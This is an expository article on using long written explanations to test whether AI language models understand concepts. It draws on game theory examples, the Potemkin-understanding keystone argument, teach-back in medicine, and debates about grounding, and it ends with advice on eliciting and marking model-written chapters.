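# Long explanations as a test of whether an AI model understands a concept

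## What the test is and where it comes from

A long-explanation test is a way of finding out whether an AI model understands a concept. An evaluator asks the model to write about the concept at length, as a lesson, a chapter or even a textbook, then checks whether the definition is right and whether the worked examples come out as the text says. The evaluator also checks whether the model can use what it wrote. A model that has defined a term correctly should be able to apply the definition to a new case and recognise its own examples when shown them without labels.

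The models are language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. They write fluently about nearly any subject that has a textbook. If a student wrote a clear chapter on game theory, it would be decent evidence that the student had learned some of it. But a language model was trained on many such chapters, so it may be able to write one without understanding the subject.

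### Concepts, benchmarks and judges

A concept is a rule, category or principle that settles many cases. The boiling point of water at sea level is a single fact, whereas "strictly dominant strategy", a term from game theory, is a concept because someone who understands it can work out whether any given game has one.

Evaluators usually measure what models know with short benchmarks, which are fixed sets of brief questions with an answer key, often multiple choice. These benchmarks are cheap to run, the same for every model, and can be scored without judgement. But a model that guesses will get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The questions or their answers may also have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Even when a model has neither guessed nor seen the question before, a right answer is weak evidence of understanding. *Designing an AI Agent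 That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) cites research on physics students who reported solving more than a thousand textbook problems on average and still held common misconceptions about mechanics.

Contamination can also affect long explanations, since the usual definition of almost any concept appears many times in the training data. The data are much less likely to contain the answer to a new question that an evaluator writes about the explanation the model has just given.

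A long text has no answer key, so someone has to read it, and often the reader is a judge model, a language model that grades text. What its grade means depends heavily on the instruction it receives. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, a 2026 paper on steering language models, prints in full an instruction that has a judge model rate the coherence of an answer from 0 to 100. The top of the scale is for an answer showing that the answering model "clearly understood the question", but the instruction adds that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. That is reasonable for a measure of coherence alone, but it would be a bad mistake to treat the score as a measure of whether the model understood the subject.

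### A worked example: the strictly dominant strategy

In game theory a game is any situation in which each player picks a strategy and the payoffs depend on what everyone picked. A strategy is strictly dominant for a player if it pays that player more than every other strategy open to the player, whatever the others do. In symbols, $s^*$ is strictly dominant if

$$u(s^*, t) > u(s, t)$$

for every other strategy $s$ of that player and every combination $t$ of the other players' choices, where $u$ is the player's payoff.

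In this game, one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. The table shows only the first player's payoffs, because the second player's payoffs don't affect whether Up or Down is dominant.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 2 |
| Down | 1 | 0 |

Against Left, Up pays 3 and Down pays 1. Against Right, Up pays 2 and Down pays 0. Up is better both times, so Up is strictly dominant. Now change the payoffs:

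| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 1 |
| Down | 2 | 2 |

Up is still better against Left, 3 to 2, but Down is better against Right, 2 to 1, so the first player has no strictly dominant strategy.

The game without a dominant strategy is more useful to an examiner. Someone who wrongly believes that the dominant strategy is the one with the biggest number in its row gets the first game right but answers "Up" on the second, which is wrong. Someone who picks the row with the higher average also gets the first game right, and will probably get the second right too, because both rows average 2. To catch that error, the examiner has to raise the 3 to a 5, so that the average favours Up but neither strategy dominates. The choice of cases therefore matters a good deal, because someone can give a few correct verdicts while using any of several wrong rules.

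The word "strictly" needs a separate example. If Up's payoff against Right in the first game were 0 instead of 2, Up would tie with Down there. Up would still never do worse than Down, but it would no longer be strictly dominant.

### What "understanding" means

In this test, understanding a concept means being able to explain it, recognise and produce instances of it, and apply it to new cases, all in ways that are consistent with one another. A model that defines strict dominance correctly but then calls Up dominant in the second game does not understand the concept in this sense, or at least not fully.

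*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes a similar idea. For example, someone who understands what a haiku is could define it, write haikus on arbitrary topics, and tell whether any given poem is one. The paper considers the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, and defines an "interpretation" of the concept as any function that marks each string 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). For strict dominance, the correct interpretation gives 1 to the claim that Up is strictly dominant in the first game above, and 0 to the same claim about the second. Understanding the concept completely means having an interpretation that matches the correct one on every string. Nobody can check every string, so every test of understanding uses a sample to infer the rest. With people, a small set of well-chosen questions, called a keystone, can be enough for that inference, but whether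 it can be enough with language models is a separate question.

Some philosophers mean something more by "understanding." John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knows no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding any of it, however good the answers were. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had similarly argued in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing (1950) replied that, taken to its extreme, this standard would mean nobody could know that anyone else thinks. He expected most of its supporters to abandon the argument rather than accept that conclusion, but not everyone has. Searle's objection would still apply to a model that passed every part of a long-explanation test, because the test measures only what a model can do.

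### Explaining a subject and explaining oneself

Researchers also use "explanation" for a model's account of why it gave a particular answer. This self-explanation should be kept separate from the explanation of a subject, because the two have different standards of correctness.

Suppose a model says that Up is strictly dominant in the first game "because 3 is more than 1 and 2 is more than 0". Anyone can confirm from the table that this reasoning is correct, but the table doesn't show whether the model used it to reach its answer. The model may have picked the row with the biggest number, or seen a similar table in training, and come up with the explanation afterwards.

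The two literatures therefore use different criteria for explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of models' predictions, calls for explanations that reflect the underlying computation as precisely as possible (faithfulness), make sense to users (plausibility) and help users do what they are trying to do (utility). A further measure is counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model would do on a changed input. *ELI-Why* (2025), by contrast, deals with explanations of subjects, given in answer to "why" questions. Its annotators judged whether an explanation introduced a concept that was new to them and connected it with something they already knew, not whether it was faithful to the model's inner workings.

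Writers on study skills also use "self-explanation" to mean explaining a subject to oneself, which is closer to the first sense than to the second.

### The human practices behind the test

The oldest relevant practice is the viva voce, an oral examination in which examiners hold candidates to their own explanations by questioning them about work they have already submitted. Turing brought it into the discussion of machines. In his imitation game, an interrogator questions two hidden players, one of them a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing remarked that the game without the second player is the viva, which examiners use to find out whether someone "really understands something" or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

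Turing then imagined an oral exam for a machine that had written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The interrogator points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr. Pickwick would not mind being compared to it. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. With each question, the interrogator changes a small detail and asks what follows, and by the end the machine is relying on a distinction that is not in the poem. Turing contrasted this machine with one that merely contained a recording of someone reading a sonnet, which could reproduce the sonnet but could not answer follow-up questions.

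Universities have recently used language models as examiners. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) proposes a virtual viva in which the student uploads an essay and the model replies only with questions about it, each based on the student's last answer. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a working system at New York University's business school, where three models grade the transcript separately, read one another's assessments and then revise their own. The paper argues that a student who reasons through a follow-up question and shifts when challenged has shown understanding "in a way no artifact can fake". This claim about students depends on how much a person can plausibly have memorised, and applying it to a language model would require allowing for far more memorisation.

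Cho's agent for introductory physics also challenges correct answers. The student makes a prediction, explains it in everyday words, and then has to defend it when the agent changes one variable in the scene. If the student gives up a correct idea at this point, Cho calls it a "cave". An ordinary right-or-wrong question cannot detect a cave, because the student's first answer was right. So far only scripted, simulated students have used the agent, in a little over 40 runs, so it is better evidence about how to design such questions than about how often students cave.

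#### Feynman and the technique named after him

In the "Feynman Technique", a learner picks a poorly understood idea, writes an explanation of it on a blank page as if teaching someone else, and goes back to the textbook when stuck. The technique is named after the physicist Richard Feynman, but he did not create it. The writer Scott Young (2024) says he came up with it himself and based it only loosely on Feynman's practices. Learning Subwiki's *Feynman technique* dates the modern form to about August 2011. Popular accounts often cite the technique when they trace the idea that explaining proves understanding to Feynman.

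Feynman did say something close to it, though about checking teaching. In a 1966 talk to science teachers, printed as Feynman (1969), in *What is Science?*, he complained about a first-grade book that showed a wind-up toy dog, asked what makes it move, and wanted the answer "energy makes it move". His test was to have the pupil say what the lesson had taught without using the new word. Without "energy", the pupil has nothing to say about the dog, and so has learned a definition and no science. (A pupil who had opened up the toy could talk about the spring and the gears.)

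Goodstein, a colleague of Feynman's at Caltech, also tells an anecdote in his 1989 article *Richard P. Feynman, Teacher*. He asked Feynman why spin-1/2 particles obey Fermi-Dirac statistics, a basic rule about how particles such as electrons behave in groups. Feynman promised a lecture for first-year students, but came back a few days later and said he could not do it: "That means we really don't understand it." Goodstein calls this the standard by which Feynman judged whether something was really understood. Feynman was inferring a lack of understanding from a failed explanation. A long-explanation test mostly has to determine what a good explanation proves, and the anecdote is not evidence that a good explanation shows understanding.

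Young warns that an explanation in broad terms can skip the step the writer doesn't understand and still leave the writer convinced that they understand the concept. He also thinks that the knowledge needed to explain Kirchhoff's laws of electric circuits only partly overlaps with the knowledge needed to solve a circuit. If that is true of people, an evaluator should not take a chapter written by a model as proof that the model can do the exercises.

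#### Teachback, and teach-back at the doctor's

In the 1970s, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask made "teachback" part of a theory of learning. In teachback, a student who has learned a topic teaches it back to the teacher, who can ask how and why at any point. Pask required the student to be able to reconstruct the lesson, not just repeat it.

Medicine has a practice with nearly the same name, teach-back, in which a clinician asks a patient to say in their own words what they need to know or do. *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), says that patients asked "Do you understand?" often say yes because they wrongly believe they do or are embarrassed to admit they do not. Further guidance from AHRQ warns that patients who parrot the clinician's words may not have understood. It also says that teach-back tests how well the clinician explained, not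 the patient. Similarly, when a model does the teaching, what the learner can do afterwards can be used to assess the model.

AHRQ recommends pairing patients' own explanations with a "show-me" method, because many patients who correctly say how much medicine to take, and when, make mistakes when asked to demonstrate the dose. Lin, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports a similar conclusion from a 2006 study of prescription labels, which found that people who could read the instructions could not necessarily take the medicine properly. Asking for a demonstration as well as an explanation is probably the most useful thing the test for models can borrow from medicine.

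The effectiveness of teach-back is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Closing the loop* (2003), an early study of doctors and diabetic patients with low health literacy, found that the doctors checked recall or comprehension for only 15 of 124 new concepts. Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have good blood-sugar control, but the study had only 74 patients, the estimate was very imprecise, and a study of this kind cannot show that the checking was the cause. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. It found moderate-certainty evidence that programmes including teach-back made parents' dosing of medicines safer, but only low-certainty evidence that they improved knowledge. Most of this research measures whether patients do better after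 teach-back, so it provides little evidence on whether a good teach-back is an accurate sign of understanding.

### The steps in order

When applied to a language model, these practices form a sequence that has to start with the explanation, because several later steps use it.

1. The evaluator obtains the explanation, for instance a chapter on dominance for first-year students, with a definition and worked games.
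2. Human readers or a judge model mark it. Does the definition include "whatever the others do", and do the payoffs in each example bear out the verdict?
3. The evaluator questions the model about its own text, say by changing one payoff in one of its tables and asking whether the verdict still holds.
4. The model uses the concept on cases that are not in the text. It looks for a strictly dominant strategy in an unfamiliar game, or builds a game that has none.
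5. The evaluator checks whether the model agrees with itself. In a fresh conversation, the model sees a game that it earlier produced as an example of strict dominance, and has to say whether the game contains a strictly dominant strategy.
6. The model teaches the concept to a learner, whose test scores before and after show what the teaching achieved. Or the roles change, and the model explains back something that the evaluator has just taught it.

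## When a good explanation is evidence of understanding

Someone who hears a clear, correct explanation usually concludes that the speaker understands the subject. Wilkenfeld et al. argue that people require a deeper explanation to say that someone understands why something happens than to say that someone knows why. Their reason is that people want to keep track of whom to consult, and a person who can explain something in depth can probably answer more kinds of questions about it. An evaluator who reads a model's chapter on dominance and concludes that the model understands dominance is likewise assuming that a model that can explain the concept can also answer other questions about it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives a formal account of when that assumption holds.

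### The keystone argument

An interpretation of a concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of relevant strings, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains the interpretations that people can have, so every member other than $f^*$ is a way a person might misunderstand the concept. Enormously many misunderstandings are conceivable, but the paper's premise is that people have only a few of them, and that these are predictable. Its example is a person who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the usual rule is 5, 7 and 5. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so an examiner finds the mistake quickly.

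A keystone is a minimal set of strings $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ that separates the correct interpretation from all the human misunderstandings:

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

Suppose that people understood haikus in only three ways. The table shows whether someone with each understanding would call a given poem a haiku.

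| What the person believes | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 3-3-3 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | yes | no | no |
| The lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables | no | yes | no |
| Any three short lines will do | yes | yes | yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only a person with the correct rule rejects it. The 5-7-5 and 3-3-3 poems form a keystone only together, because the person who accepts any three short lines gets the 5-7-5 poem right, and the person who thinks the rule is 5-8-5 gets the 3-3-3 poem right.

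A model might count syllables correctly unless the poem contains a numeral, and count "17" as one syllable. It would reject the 5-8-5 poem and so pass the keystone, but it would misjudge poems with numerals. An examiner who designed the test for people would have had no reason to include such a poem, since people don't make that mistake.

The paper's name for this condition is potemkin understanding. A model has it if its interpretation $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on every string in a keystone but $f \neq f^*$. Each string on which the two disagree is a potemkin. The set of interpretations that language models can have is $\mathcal{F}_l$. The paper's main result is that keystones are a valid test of models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, that is, if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. A corollary is that a single case of potemkin understanding shows that the keystone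 is not a valid test of models.

The argument requires only that every misunderstanding models have is also one that people have. A keystone will then catch all of them, even if people have other misunderstandings that models don't. A keystone might also catch an error that no person makes, but this isn't guaranteed.

The same reasoning applies to short benchmarks, many of which take their questions from exams for people. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source, whatever its misunderstandings are like. But to conclude that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do, the evaluator has to assume that there are no potemkins.

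The definition is so strict that one wrong verdict anywhere in $\mathcal{X}$ is enough for potemkin understanding. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts a syllable doesn't understand haikus. A model's error rate after it passes the keystone is therefore more informative than whether it ever makes an error. The paper found that this rate was high in seven models from 2024 and early 2025.

### The same argument in probabilities

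With a perfect keystone, nobody who misunderstands the concept passes. Ordinary explanations are less reliable than that, so it helps to restate the argument in terms of probability. Let $a$ be the chance that someone who understands the concept explains it well, $b$ the chance that someone who doesn't understand it explains it well anyway, and $p$ the examiner's estimate, before hearing the explanation, that the candidate understands. After a good explanation the estimate should be

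$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, $a/b$. The figures below are invented, and both rows start from $p$ = 50%.

| Candidate | Explains well if it understands ($a$) | Explains well if it doesn't ($b$) | Estimate after a good explanation | Estimate after a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Model | 98% | 70% | 58% | 6% |

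The person's explanation has a likelihood ratio of 18, which nearly settles whether they understand dominance. The model's explanation has a ratio of 1.4, which barely changes the estimate, even though the model is better at explaining. The difference comes entirely from $b$. A person who doesn't understand dominance will usually get stuck somewhere when writing a chapter about it, while a model may have seen hundreds of such chapters.

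A bad explanation is strong evidence against understanding in both rows, and slightly stronger for the model. When a system that can nearly always give the textbook account of a concept fails to, something is probably wrong. Feynman reasoned the same way about the lecture he abandoned.

A correct definition is little evidence of understanding when models nearly always give one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. If a share $p$ of all cases (a model paired with a concept) involve understanding, then the share among cases with a correct definition can be at most $p/0.942$. A correct definition could therefore raise an estimate from 50% to at most 53%. Those definitions were short, and a whole chapter has more places to go wrong, so the limit for long explanations may be looser.

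Asking for more explanations improves the estimate slowly. With a ratio of 1.4, it would take nine good explanations to match the person's one, and only if they were independent. They wouldn't be, since a model that has memorised one account of dominance has probably memorised several. A correct answer to a question that is hard to answer from memory is much stronger evidence. Suppose that 95% of models that understand dominance answer such a question correctly, and 20% of the others do. One correct answer on top of the good explanation raises the estimate from 58% to about 87%, and a second, if it is independent of the first, raises it to about 97%.

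### Whether the premise holds for people

The keystone argument assumes that explanations work as a test of people's understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on this subject in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

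Participants rated their understanding higher before writing the explanations than afterwards, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

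Surveys find a similar gap outside the laboratory. In *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, an international study, over 70% of respondents first said they could explain climate change, but only 41% picked the scientifically accepted account from three options. That is not far above the third who would succeed by guessing on a single question of this kind.

These results give good reason to distrust people who say they understand something, but little reason to distrust their explanations, because the participants lowered their ratings after trying to explain. If anything, the illusion is a reason to ask for an explanation.

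People rate their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain how it works. At least part of this fall may be a general loss of confidence, though researchers long assumed that it happens because explaining a device reveals gaps in what one knows about that device. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found in three preregistered studies that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. The wording of the question may also explain part of people's initial overestimate of their understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may confuse knowing how to operate it with knowing how its parts interact.

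None of these studies measured $b$, the share of people who don't understand something and explain it well anyway. The illusion could still affect the test by misleading the reader. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a quite shallow explanation for a deep one, including when it comes from an AI. Someone marking a model's chapter on a subject they know only slightly could make this mistake.

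#### Students who memorise

A simpler and more damaging objection to the premise is that students memorise definitions. Many people can recite the definition of a strictly dominant strategy but can't find one in a table. In the framework's terms, such a student's interpretation agrees with $f^*$ on the definition but differs from it elsewhere. That interpretation belongs to $\mathcal{F}_h$, so the definition is not a keystone, even for people.

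*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* partly concedes this, saying that a teacher may not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. The paper therefore simulates larger keystones, which combine the definition with questions about whether particular examples fit the concept. Models that passed these did only modestly better on ten further questions of the same kind.

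This is informative about models, but the objection was about people. The paper doesn't report how often people who define a concept correctly then fail the tasks it set the models. It only gives examples of errors that a person who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make. It also gives no procedure for proving that a set of questions is a keystone, and such a procedure would seem to require a complete list of human misunderstandings. Students memorise types of problem as well as definitions. The physics students' misconceptions survived all those textbook problems, which suggests that applying a concept isn't reliable evidence of understanding either, if the task resembles the exercises in the book.

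The objection weakens the inference for people but doesn't make it useless. If memorising raised $b$ from 5% to 30%, a good explanation would still raise the estimate from 50% to 75%. The objection also implies that people and models differ here in degree, because a student can memorise some of a syllabus, while a language model may have memorised several versions of nearly all of it.

#### Experts who explain badly

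People can also do something well and explain it badly. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on maths tutors who respond to the mistakes of children in first to fifth grade. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned what they said into a three-step method. Cho and colleagues instead had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write out the experts' thinking as guidance. They gave it 320 tutoring conversations to work from, each with both a novice's and an expert's reply to the mistake.

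GPT-4o then wrote replies to new mistakes using one of the two sets of guidance, and scored them from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the experts' behaviour scored 0.246 points higher than replies based on the experts' stated method. In a second experiment, human novices wrote the replies. Relative to the experts, novices given the guidance drawn from behaviour scored 0.517 points higher than novices given the stated method.

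This is some evidence that the experts left things out, but the effect is small and narrower than the paper's title suggests. Among the novices, the clear gain was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guidance did not do significantly better than the experts' method when it also had to fit into three steps, so the interview format may have lost some of what the experts knew. The experts' own replies also scored 0.675 points below GPT-4o's best set, so on this scoring they are not an ideal example of people who perform extremely well but can't explain how.

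Still, inarticulate experts surely exist, and they affect a different part of the inference from memorising students. Suppose that only 60% of people who understand a concept can explain it well, with $b$ back at 5%. A good explanation still takes the estimate to 92%. After a bad explanation, though, the estimate falls only to 30%, where before it fell to 10%. An examiner who hears a poor explanation should therefore be slower to fail the candidate, and should ask for a demonstration. (Where understanding includes the ability to explain, as it does in this test, such an expert lacks a part of it but may have the rest.)

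### Whether text can show understanding at all

So far the argument has assumed that enough good behaviour, of the right kinds, would show that a model understands. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reject this for any system trained only to predict text. They distinguish form, meaning marks on a page or bytes in a file, from meaning, which they define as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

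between expressions $e$ in $E$ and the communicative intents $i$ in $I$ that people use them to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Text alone, they argue, doesn't contain enough information to learn the relation, however much of it there is.

Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", a reply that B often gave. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and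 asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not give a useful answer. They put a similar request to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice in such a case.

Bender and Koller's argument contains a claim about definitions and a separate prediction about behaviour. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that their definition of understanding rules out systems that deal only in form. No mark on a long-explanation test could count for or against that claim. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) adds that the argument doesn't, on its own, predict how models will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. Writing a chapter and answering questions about it is such a task. Bender and Koller do predict, however, that a system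 trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep talking about new things and the system can't memorise a reply to all of them. An evaluator can check this prediction by asking about cases that no textbook contains.

Bender and Koller's premise also fits current models less well than it fit GPT-2. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs, or from datasets that label how pieces of text relate. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that since 2023, models have become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools.

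*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) disputes the idea that a word needs a direct link to the world to have meaning. On one respectable view, conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other words and its role in inference. "The first baby born on 1st July 2037", for example, has a meaning although nobody can point to the baby. Even if words do need a link to the world, Pavlick argues, the link can be indirect. Readers of the article learn to refer to Pavlick's grandmother without having met her, because Pavlick had met her. A model that learns "red" from people who have seen red may be in the same position. Pavlick also describes an experiment in which researchers showed language models the names of the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models then chose the right word for distant colours,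 such as navy, at a rate well above chance but far from perfect.

Pavlick asks whether language models can serve as models of human understanding. For that purpose, successes and failures on tasks settle little until researchers know what produces them inside the network. Pavlick does not claim that good behaviour proves understanding, and on this view a potemkin is no more conclusive than a perfect chapter. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model will do with a concept needs to know less than Pavlick does, but still has to generalise from tested cases to untested ones, and knowing the mechanism would help with that too.

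The disagreement has continued as models have improved. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Yildirim and Paul's view that models have "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that support useful predictions, but lack grounded conceptual understanding. It also cites van Rooij and Guest, who call current systems "decoys" because good performance on a task may lead researchers to see human-like cognition that isn't there. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) responds to a common form of scepticism by arguing that cognitive abilities come in degrees, among people as well as machines, so a difference between a model and a person doesn't show that the model lacks the ability altogether. If that is right, it is also a reason not to read too much into the strict definition of potemkin understanding, under which one wrong verdict is enough.

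How much the dispute matters for a particular test probably depends on the concept. A model that explains "red" may be missing something that questions in text would never reveal. For "strictly dominant strategy", the payoff table contains everything needed to check an answer. Bender and Koller say that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do. But they allow that if the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, a learner equipped to interpret them could conceivably learn the meaning of Java. A game theory textbook contains many similar pairs, each a payoff table with its solution. Bender and Koller's argument therefore gives much less reason to dismiss a good performance on dominance than on colours.

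## Obtaining a long explanation and marking it

An evaluator who asks a model for a chapter on dominance has to decide how long the chapter should be, whom it is for, whether the model may consult sources, and whether it writes everything in one pass or plans and revises. These decisions affect the chapter so much that a poor chapter may reflect how the evaluator asked for it more than what the model understands.

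### What to ask for

The concept should be precise enough for a marker to check whether the examples fit it. Strict dominance is suitable. "Rationality" would be a poor choice because experts disagree about what it is, so a marker could not fairly call an unusual account wrong.

Choosing an obscure concept gives limited protection against memorised accounts, because developers also train models on textbooks written by other models. *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 686,000 such books on more than 15,000 disciplines and subfields. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by inventing a variant of a concept, such as a strategy that must beat every other strategy by at least 2 points, whatever the other players do.

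A longer explanation mainly gives a misunderstanding more chances to show. A text with $n$ claims has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of claims to check for conflicts, so a paragraph with 6 claims has 15 pairs and a chapter with 200 has 19,900. Most of these pairs concern different things and could never conflict. Still, a model with a wrong idea about ties can easily define strict dominance correctly, whereas twenty worked games will probably expose the error.

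But length also tests abilities that have little to do with the concept. The model has to plan the chapter, keep track of what it has already written, and stay readable for thousands of words. It also has to make an effort, which means generating text to plan, draft and check before answering. A model that understands dominance could do badly at any of these. Good style can also make a weak chapter look better than it is.

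Tao and colleagues measured how much the procedure matters for whole books. Their full system finds sources, sorts them into topics, creates a table of contents, and writes each section using extracts from the sources. They compared 100 of its books with matching books from simpler procedures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every book from 1 to 10.

| How the system wrote the book | Overall score |
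|---|---|
| The whole book in one pass | 6.12 |
| Section by section, from a plan based only on the subject's name | 9.07 |
| Section by section, from a plan based on sources | 9.21 |
| The same, with extracts from the sources supplied for each section | 9.38 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from making a plan and writing one section at a time, even when the plan used no sources. This is partly because the books written in one pass were far too short. The target was 30,000 to 40,000 words, and they were about a quarter as long as the full system's books.

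Planning helped so much that lack of knowledge about the subject was probably not the main problem with the one-pass books. However, in the full system one model drew up the plans and another wrote the sections, so the plans may have contained information that the second model lacked. Also, a single judge model gave all the scores, and it may rate books higher just for their length.

Supplying extracts during the writing modestly raised the scores for factual accuracy (by 0.32 points) and examples (by 0.35). An evaluator who wants to know what a model understands should still withhold sources at first, because a model given a textbook can produce a correct chapter by rewording it. A chapter written with sources is a useful comparison. If the errors disappear, the model was probably missing facts, and if they remain, the problem is more likely to be in how it uses facts.

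The intended reader also affects the difficulty. Tao and colleagues had a judge model screen the tables of contents, and it rejected about 24% of those for high-school students but only about 3% of those for college students, researchers or practitioners. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of simplifying university-level sources. The choice of reader may also change which model looks best. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had nine models converse with simulated learners at three levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall ranking with advanced learners, but came sixth for how much novices learned.

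Since the procedure has such a large effect, it makes sense to collect at least two chapters from each model. A chapter written in one pass shows what the model produces by default, while one that it has planned and revised is a better guide to what it can explain. But if a person or another model points out mistakes between drafts, the final text partly reflects that editor's understanding.

### Marking a short passage

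Suppose that a model has written the following (invented) passage for first-year students.

> A strategy is strictly dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any other strategy, whatever the other players do. No player can have more than one. Suppose a shop and its rival each choose a high or a low price. If the rival's price is high, the shop earns 5 by charging a low price and 4 by charging a high one. If the rival's price is low, the shop earns 2 either way. A low price is therefore the shop's strictly dominant strategy. A player with a strictly dominant strategy can choose it without predicting what anyone else will do.

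The marker starts by splitting the text into claims. Leaving out the sentence that sets up the example, there are six:

1. A strictly dominant strategy pays more than any other, whatever the other players do.
2. No player has more than one strictly dominant strategy.
3. Against a high-price rival, the shop earns 5 with a low price and 4 with a high price.
4. Against a low-price rival, the shop earns 2 with either price.
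5. A low price is strictly dominant for the shop.
6. A player with a strictly dominant strategy can choose it without predicting the others' choices.

Next, the marker checks each claim against a reliable source, such as a game theory textbook. Claims 1, 2 and 6 are correct. Claims 3 and 4 describe an imaginary shop, so no source can confirm or refute them. Claim 5 is about the same shop, so the marker can check it only against the rest of the passage.

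The marker then compares the claims and finds that 4 and 5 conflict. If the shop earns 2 at either price, a low price doesn't earn more than a high one in that case, so it isn't strictly dominant. But this conflict depends on claim 1. A *weakly* dominant strategy may tie with another as long as it is never worse and sometimes better, so the payoffs and the verdict would have been compatible if the passage had been about weak dominance. A program that compares two sentences at a time will therefore detect the problem only if it already has the right definition. Checking every set of three claims isn't practical, since a chapter with 200 claims has 1,313,400 such sets.

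It is much quicker to test each worked example against the definition it is supposed to illustrate. For a low price to be strictly dominant, both 5 > 4 and 2 > 2 would have to be true, but 2 > 2 is false, so the mistake is clear at once, however long the chapter is.

The passage doesn't show which claim is mistaken. Perhaps the model wrote the wrong number instead of 1 for what the high price earns against a low-price rival. Or it may have misunderstood "strictly" and treated a tie as good enough. The marker can record the contradiction now, but has to question the model to find out which explanation is right.

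Finally, the marker checks order and coverage. The order is fine, because the passage defines its term before using it. The coverage is worse, because a first-year student also needs to see a game with no strictly dominant strategy and to learn what happens when two strategies tie. The passage's own example contains a tie, which the model might have detected if it had tried to explain ties.

### Checklists for coverage and depth

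To mark coverage fairly, someone has to list in advance what the text should contain. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with experts to write such checklists for *ExpertLongBench*, whose 11 tasks span nine fields and include writing clinical notes and giving feedback to students. The checklist for summaries of legal cases has 26 items and took more than ten hours of expert effort.

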